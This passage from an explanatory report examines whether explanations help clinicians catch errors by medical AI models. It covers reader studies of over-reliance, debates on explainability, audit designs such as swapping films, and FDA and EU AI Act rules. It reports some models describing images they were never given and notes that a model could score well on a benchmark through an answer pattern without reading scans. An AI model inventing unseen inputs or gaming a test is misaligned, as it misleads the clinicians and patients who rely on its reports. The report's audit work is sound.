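When the advice was wrong, physicians in both groups gave the wrong diagnosis about three times in four, although the boxes were the better explanation by the measure in the last row. An explanation that helped physicians tell good advice from bad would have raised accuracy in both of the first two rows. The difference in the second row was not statistically significant, and there were too few cases of wrong advice to rule out an effect in either direction. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

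The physicians moved towards the advice faster when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. They didn't rate the boxes as significantly more useful, so the explanations seem to have influenced them without their noticing. They had all looked at the film before seeing the advice, but that evidently wasn't enough to protect them.

Following a machine's advice without enough scrutiny is called automation bias or over-reliance. Ud Din and colleagues found it in other small studies. In one, ten clinicians accepted 86% of a model's predictions, even though the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding more detailed explanations made them less accurate than showing the AI's output alone. The explanations didn't change their trust in the system, so the amount of detail on the screen may have been the problem.

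The review also discusses two studies outside its main count. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical scores reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had drawn those explanations by hand, so a poor heat map algorithm can't account for the result. The other study tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they didn't look at the explanations any more closely when the advice was unsafe.

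These findings cast doubt on the usual advice to doctors. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the review for radiologists, says that a model focusing on the wrong part of the image should raise an immediate red flag. Most clinicians in Jabbour's experiment apparently weren't alarmed by this. The review also warns doctors not to simply pick the explanation that fits their own view when two explanation methods disagree. It recommends looking at the validation data and reporting the disagreement to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team.

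### Would examples or concepts work better?

Ud Din and colleagues found that 37 of the 51 studies used heat maps or similar ratings of importance. They argue that examples and clinical concepts show more promise, because a doctor has to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a coloured area.

The only two studies with a positive safety result used designs of this kind. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, a format its designers called "judicial". This improved their accuracy and matched their trust more closely to the model's reliability. In the other, 16 readers saw similar earlier cases instead of an overlay, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both results are worth following up, but the groups were small.

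These designs may also work because reading an argument against pneumonia makes doctors think again about pneumonia, whether or not that argument played any part in the model's calculation. If so, the format helps doctors diagnose the patient but doesn't show them what the model has learned. Researchers could test this by having a colleague with no access to the model write the arguments, then checking whether the benefit remained.

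One study suggests that explanations using examples and concepts can fail to prevent over-reliance. Six clinicians saw prototypes and scores for named features, and their confidence rose whether the prediction was correct or incorrect. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this study under heat maps, as evidence that those don't prevent over-reliance, but it tested examples and concepts.

Most of the other evidence on concept-based explanations is about how much clinicians liked them. In a pregnancy ultrasound study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about three quarters of cases. RadPRISM's readers graded its output but didn't use it to make a diagnosis.

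Two prostate MRI studies come closest to directly comparing heat maps with concepts. In one, ten radiologists who used heat maps and similar methods didn't detect lesions any better, and they complained that the maps marked the wrong places. In the other, seven radiologists who worked with concepts they could adjust scored lesions more accurately and reported better understanding. The two studies differed in more than the explanation, so a fair test would give the same radiologists the same model, with heat maps for some cases and concepts for others.

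### What happens in hospitals

Experiments may exaggerate how much doctors use explanations, because participants know that the AI is being tested. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received a model's predictions and Grad-CAM heat maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Another study, at three centres, reported a significant improvement. If busy doctors ignore the whole system, its mistakes won't mislead them, but explanations can't help them catch those mistakes.

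There is almost no evidence on whether explanations help doctors notice when a multimodal model in intensive care is wrong. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, reviewed 86 studies of such models, 32 of which used some method of explanation. None tested whether the explanations led to better or faster decisions without adding to the doctor's workload or encouraging over-reliance. When researchers did involve clinicians, they usually had them compete with the model rather than work with it.

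This is a serious gap because the most common task was to predict whether a patient would die. As with xHAIM's predictions, doctors can't check a predicted risk of death against the record. An explanation that lists blood pressure and kidney function will nearly always look sensible, since both matter in almost every critically ill patient.

Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over months of use to see whether they learned when to distrust a model, or whether they stopped looking at the explanations. They also found none that measured the effect on patients' health.

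### Does medicine need explanations at all?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that doctors shouldn't rely on explanations of individual predictions. They gave two main reasons. First, explanations produced after the fact only approximate what the model did, and they can be wrong for the patient in question. Second, even when a heat map is correct, people have to decide what it means, and they tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used themselves. They concluded that thorough validation, which means testing the model's performance on many patients and in different settings, is a better safeguard.

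The reader studies support the second premise. In Jabbour's study, heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, but clinicians still followed the biased predictions. Validation can fail too, because it covers only the patients and conditions that someone thought to test. Zech's pneumonia network did very well on pooled X-rays from two hospitals, partly because it could detect which hospital an X-ray came from. Explanations can suggest what else to test. For example, altered images used as explanations led DeGrave's team to check whether colour affected skin-cancer classifiers.

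Ghassemi and her co-authors can accept that example, since they think explanations are useful for developing and auditing models. They object to using them as reassurance about a particular patient. The evidence so far fits that distinction fairly well. Teams with time, many cases and the means to run further tests have found shortcuts with the help of explanations, but individual clinicians looking at one case have mostly not been able to.

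London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that if doctors may prescribe a drug because trials show that it works, they should be allowed to use an opaque model whose accuracy has been shown as carefully. He points out that medicine has long used treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.

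The analogy is weak in one respect, because an aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can change with the scanner, the patients or the way doctors write notes. Evidence from one hospital is therefore a weaker guide to how a model will perform elsewhere than to how a drug will. London could reply that this calls for more local testing, which a heat map can't replace. That seems right, but then his argument justifies using only models that have passed such tests. Yang and colleagues reviewed 86 intensive-care studies, and only eight of the models had been tested on outside data, where the area under the curve fell by an average of 3.5%. Most of these models therefore lack the validation that London's argument relies on in place of explanations, and they don't have a tested explanation either.

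In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Rudin argues that an explanation added later to an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. She also disputes that accurate models have to be opaque, especially when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and laboratory results. She concludes that developers should build models whose actual calculation people can follow, like the points in CURB-65.

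This argument is strong for a risk score based on a few laboratory values. A hospital that can get the same accuracy from a readable formula has little reason to buy an opaque one. Scans and free text are harder because they first have to be turned into meaningful items, and a neural network usually does that. Even in a concept bottleneck model, the score for "effusion" may also reflect whether the image came from a portable machine.

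Rudin's proposal also solves only part of the problem seen in the reader studies. It can make the explanation faithful, but doctors still have to notice when the reasons are bad. In the small study with prototypes and feature scores, clinicians became more confident in wrong predictions too, and in Bogani's experiments, many of the people who could correct concepts never did. With a readable model, though, a doctor who spots a mistake can correct it and see the result, and other people can inspect the whole formula before anyone uses it on a patient.

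Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021) that patients can make informed choices only if doctors can tell them why one option is better than another. A doctor who doesn't understand the model behind a recommendation can't give that reason. On this view, validation isn't enough even when the model is very accurate, because patients are owed a reason as well as a good result.

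Doctors can often give medical reasons without explaining the model. If a model draws attention to a lump and a biopsy shows cancer, the biopsy is the reason for the operation. The patient doesn't need to know which pixels the model used. When there is no such confirmation, as with a predicted risk of dying, a plausible explanation that misrepresents how the model made its prediction could do harm, because the doctor would unknowingly give the patient a false reason. According to the news report, patients like counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the prediction. This preference increases the risk, because an appealing explanation may never have been tested on the model.

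In that situation, the doctor can still truthfully say that a computer model put the risk at 20%, that about one in five earlier patients at this hospital with a similar score died, and that nobody can say exactly how the model weighed this patient's illness. A patient could reasonably base a decision on that information or give the number little weight. But the doctor can say this only if someone at the hospital has compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes there.

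## Who can run these checks, and what does the law require?

A hospital can compare a model's scores with its patients' outcomes if it has kept records of both. Most other checks depend on what the developer lets people do with the model. A doctor usually gets a draft or a score, and perhaps a heat map. A hospital team may be able to submit cases it chooses, with some inputs removed or changed. Developers, and any outside auditors they give access to, can also read the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and use them to calculate every embedding.

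The times in this table are rough estimates for people who already have the software and the confirmed diagnoses.

| Check | Least access needed | Data | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the output with the film and the record | Screen | One patient | Minutes | Clinical |
| Ask again with a line of the note removed | Screen with editable text | One patient, several runs | About ten minutes | Clinical |
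| Compare error rates by scanner, ward or view | Saved outputs | Hundreds of cases per group | Days | Statistics |
| Withhold or swap an input | Submitting cases | About 200 correct answers per finding | Days | Simple programming and statistics |
| Cover parts of the image | Submitting edited images | Cases with the finding outlined | Days, mostly for outlining | Programming, radiology |
| Generate altered images | Submitting edited images | A generator tested on local images | Weeks | Machine learning, clinicians to compare pairs |
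| Grad-CAM or attention map | Weights, unless the product shows one | One patient | Seconds once set up | Machine learning |
| Linear probe or concept direction | Weights | Hundreds of labelled examples per concept | Days | Machine learning, clinical labelling |
| Sparse autoencoder | Weights | Often hundreds of thousands of images | Weeks or months | Specialist machine learning, clinicians to check names |

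*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises radiologists to choose a method based on the clinical question. For example, it recommends concept activation vectors for learning whether a model uses a concept such as spiculation. But access often limits the choice, since computing those vectors requires the model's weights. For individual predictions, the review prefers LIME, a method that hides different combinations of image segments and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the model's score. A hospital team could run LIME on a product that returns a score, but would struggle with one that returns only a finished report.

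Hospitals have the most influence over their access to a model before they buy it. They could ask for the right to submit edited cases, for the model's scores as well as its text, and for notice of every new version, since an audit applies only to the version tested.

### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a vision-language model uses the film when it answers "Is there a pleural effusion?". This invented audit needs no access to the weights:

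1. The team collects 250 recent cases, half of them with an effusion, and confirms the diagnoses by ultrasound or CT. Both halves contain the same mix of portable and standing films.
2. It runs every case with the correct film and note, and keeps the 200 cases that the model gets right.
3. It runs those 200 again unchanged, to find out how often answers change by chance.
4. It runs them without the film and without mentioning that the film is missing.
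5. It runs them with a film from a patient with the opposite finding.

That makes 850 runs, or less than two and a half hours at ten seconds each. Confirming the diagnoses would take far longer.

Suppose that 50 of the 200 answers change when the team withholds the film, a rate of 25%. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* answers is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here the margin is 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 19 and 31%. If the 200 answers had been spread evenly over eight findings, each finding would have only 25 answers and a margin of 17 points. With a measured rate of 25%, the true rate could then be anywhere from 8 to 42%. The team needs about 200 correct answers for each finding it wants to check, because models can use the film for one finding and ignore it for another, as the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues showed. Halving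 the margin to 3 points would take 800 per finding.

The formula fails when no answers change, because it then gives a margin of zero. The true rate could still be as high as about 11% if none of 25 answers changed, or about 1.5% if none of 200 did.

Even a precise rate of 25% is hard to interpret. Consider a model that reads every film correctly but answers "no" whenever it has no film. If half of its correct answers were "yes", withholding the film would change only that half. If the notes often gave the diagnosis away, a model that read films perfectly might change even fewer answers. Swapping in a film with the opposite finding gives a clearer result:

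| Version of the case | Answers changed by model A | Answers changed by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same case again | 2% | 2% |
| No film | 25% | 25% |
| Film with the opposite finding | 90% | 28% |

The removal test can't distinguish between these two models. When the film contradicts the note, model A nearly always follows the film, while model B usually repeats its earlier answer, even though the film now shows the opposite. The hospital shouldn't use model B to look for effusions.

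*ECG Mirage* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that predict patients' outcomes from health records and an image of a heart tracing (ECG). Each model gets the patient's own ECG, the ECG of a patient with a different outcome, or no ECG. The paper uses the term "ECG neglect" when predictions with the patient's own ECG are no better than with either alternative, and "ECG confusion" when they are better than with no ECG but no better than with the other patient's.

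A hospital that tests a model only by removing the ECG can wrongly conclude that the model uses information from the patient's ECG. Suppose the model's error is 0.30 without an ECG, 0.25 with the patient's own and 0.25 with someone else's. Adding an ECG lowers the error, but the improvement can't come from information about this patient's heart. Perhaps the model works better when its input has the format it was trained on.

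According to the paper, a model can also seem to benefit more from the right ECG only because it does worse with the wrong one or with none. The team should therefore report accuracy on complete, correctly matched cases alongside the rates of change.

### What result should stop deployment?

Asadi and colleagues want removal tests to become standard and developers to report the difference between scores with and without the image, but they don't say how large that difference should be. *ECG Mirage* defines its two patterns by which condition gives better predictions, so it doesn't set a minimum benefit either. A hospital that runs the audit has to choose its own minimum, preferably before it sees the results.

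Some results should stop deployment under any sensible limit. If swapping in a film with the opposite finding changes the model's answers no more often than rerunning the original film does, the model is not using the film for that finding. If the model is no more accurate on local cases than a text-only baseline, the hospital has no evidence that the film contributes anything. If the model describes films it never received, the hospital needs a safeguard against failed uploads before anyone relies on the output.

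The limit should also depend on the harm a mistake could do. A radiologist who edits a draft with the film open may catch a sentence the film doesn't support. A model that decides which films wait until morning needs a stricter limit, because those films may go unread for hours.

The hospital should judge a model by the lower end of its margin of error. If the hospital requires at least 80% of answers to change with the opposite film, model A passes, since its lower end is about 86%. A model that changed 22 of 25 answers (88%) would have a lower end of about 75%, so the hospital should test more cases before accepting it.

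A model can also pass by using a shortcut in the film, because swapping films swaps the shortcut too. The team balanced portable and standing films for that reason, but it can't balance cues it doesn't know about.

### Checks while the model is in use

An audit before purchase can't show whether the model will use the image for a particular patient later. Asadi and colleagues cite a heart-imaging system that is meant to check this for every question. *MARCUS* (2026), by O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, describes the system's three specialist models, one each for ECGs, heart ultrasound and heart MRI, and a coordinating program that passes questions to them and combines their answers.

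The project's code page, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), sets out the check:

1. The program rewords the question three times, sends each version to the specialist model, and compares the answers.
2. It sends the question without the image. If the model answers with similar confidence, the program flags the original answer.
3. It calculates a confidence score from how well the reworded versions agree and how much the answers with and without the image differ. If the score is low, it refuses to answer or adds a warning.

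According to the code page, MARCUS never described an image it hadn't been given, while GPT-5 Thinking did so about 38% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 35%. These rates depend heavily on the questions, and Asadi and colleagues found much higher rates for leading models using their own questions. When tested alone, the specialist models inside MARCUS also invented images, about as often as the leading models did. The protection therefore comes from the surrounding program, so a hospital could in principle build a similar program around a model it already uses.

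The evidence that MARCUS stays accurate is harder to judge. O'Sullivan and colleagues report 70% accuracy on cases that combine several kinds of heart data, against 22 to 28% for general-purpose models. But according to the code page, "none of the other options" is the right answer to about two thirds of the MRI questions in the published benchmark. A model that learned this pattern could score well on them without reading a scan. The team did filter out questions that could be answered without images, which should remove part of the problem.

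This kind of check needs at least four runs per question. It may also reject good answers when the history alone points to the right diagnosis. Like the swap test, it can't detect a shortcut within the image. The developers describe the system as a tool for research and decision support, not a substitute for devices the regulator has cleared.

Uncertainty estimates provide another check during use. One common method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the model several times with different parts of the network switched off at random. Another compares the predictions of several models trained separately. If the predictions vary widely, the software can send the case to a doctor first. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cautions that a system can't determine whether its own estimate is still reliable in an unfamiliar setting. Models trained on the same data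 may also have learned the same shortcut and give the same wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

The easiest safeguard is to use ordinary software, without involving the model, to confirm that an image has arrived, that it is the right type, and that its patient number matches the note.

### The exemption in US law

In the United States, a model that analyses medical images counts as a medical device, however well it explains itself. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from that category, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). As the full text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) sets out, exempt software has to meet all four of these conditions:

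- It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as an ECG waveform.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

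The first condition excludes most of the multimodal models described so far, because they take X-rays, scans, slides or skin photographs as input. To illustrate the boundary, the guidance describes software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a diagnosis. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if a clinician reviews and finalizes the result. If the same software also analysed the image to produce the findings, it would be a device that the FDA oversees.

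The FDA revised this guidance twice in January 2026. The 6 January version replaced the 2022 version (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), and a 29 January version then replaced that one. The FDA issued the first revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

According to National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third condition, and now considers urgency under the fourth. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant can therefore be exempt from device rules, but software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements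 can't.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers state the intended patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, so that clinicians can judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own. This is less than the faithful explanations that the condition seems to demand. The FDA also wants the output to point out missing or corrupted inputs, which would help with the failed uploads that Asadi and colleagues worry about.

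The guidance goes a little further, stating that clinicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. A score like CURB-65 meets that standard easily. It is less clear whether a language model that reads only notes does. Its maker could argue that a description of the training data and test results is enough, since the guidance lists AI among the acceptable approaches. A sceptical doctor could reply that this doesn't show how the model weighed the facts about one patient. The guidance isn't binding, and makers may satisfy the condition in other ways.

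Models that analyse images fail the first condition, so they are regulated as devices whether or not they meet the fourth. The FDA publishes summaries for many of the devices it clears. These typically state the intended use, compare the device with one already on the market and outline the performance tests. A hospital may learn from a summary which patients the maker tested the device on, but the standard contents don't include a test of what the model relied on.

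The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published nonbinding principles on transparency in 2021 and 2024. These encourage makers to disclose performance in different patient groups, the characteristics of the training data and known limitations. They mention information about the model itself only "where appropriate".

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk and divides the duties between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions of both terms. A company that sells a model under its own name is a provider, and a hospital that uses it is a deployer. But a hospital that develops a model and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, even if it never sells it.

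Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its performance, limitations and human oversight arrangements. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or stop it.

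Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions about them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that this right doesn't apply to medical devices. The right covers a separate list of uses that includes emergency patient triage, so some patients might be able to invoke it there. The review adds that the EU's data protection law doesn't create a general right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision.

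None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, blames delays in technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that are to assess AI systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and moved the dates as follows:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
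|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission may also reduce the duties for medical devices before they take effect. A new paragraph lets it limit Articles 9 to 15, among others, where product law already gives equal or better protection. These include the articles on transparency and human oversight. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects, and it must not reduce the overall level of protection. The paragraph doesn't let it limit Article 26, which contains the deployer's own duties, such as assigning oversight to competent staff.

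Two other amendments affect hospitals directly. The Act originally required them to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The Act also now allows deployers, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. This may give hospitals a clearer legal basis for comparing a model's error rates across ethnic groups.

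### Do the rules ask for what the methods can deliver?

Model-level checks fit these rules fairly well. A provider could report swap test results for each finding in the instructions for use, along with error rates for different scanners and for portable films. Doctors could act on this information without understanding embeddings. But Article 13 requires information about performance and limitations in general terms, so a provider might comply with overall accuracy figures that don't reveal a model's failure to use the film.

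The rules cover explanations of individual cases less well, because neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 13 requires a maker to prove that a heat map or a written reason is faithful. This is sensible as long as no method can reliably give the true reason for an opaque model's output, since a strict requirement would either ban most of these models or encourage makers to supply explanations that only look right. But it also means that doctors can't treat regulatory approval as evidence that the heat map on the screen is faithful.

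Human oversight is the weakest point. Both sets of rules depend on an informed clinician to resist a wrong recommendation, but biased predictions misled the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment. A provider could give doctors all the information that Article 14 requires and still not know whether the doctors would catch an error. Only a reader study that includes wrong outputs would show this.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* says that radiologists remain professionally accountable for their judgments, although hospitals and manufacturers may share legal liability, depending on the country. But the radiologist who signs the report can usually see only what the software displays, while the developer has access to the model's weights.

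Published accounts of hospital checks mostly cover performance. The Illinois health system, for example, measured speed and accuracy and tested its pneumothorax alarm silently. Other hospitals could copy the silent test, but it can't show what a model relied on when it missed a case.

Researchers have rarely tested explanations either. The radiology review cites a count of 490 studies of deep learning in radiology published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some method of explanation, and only one formally measured the quality of its explanations. Practice may have improved since, but the review still found no agreed standard in 2026. If two vendors both advertise explainable AI, a hospital therefore has no common measure for comparing their explanations, though it can run the same 250 cases through both products.
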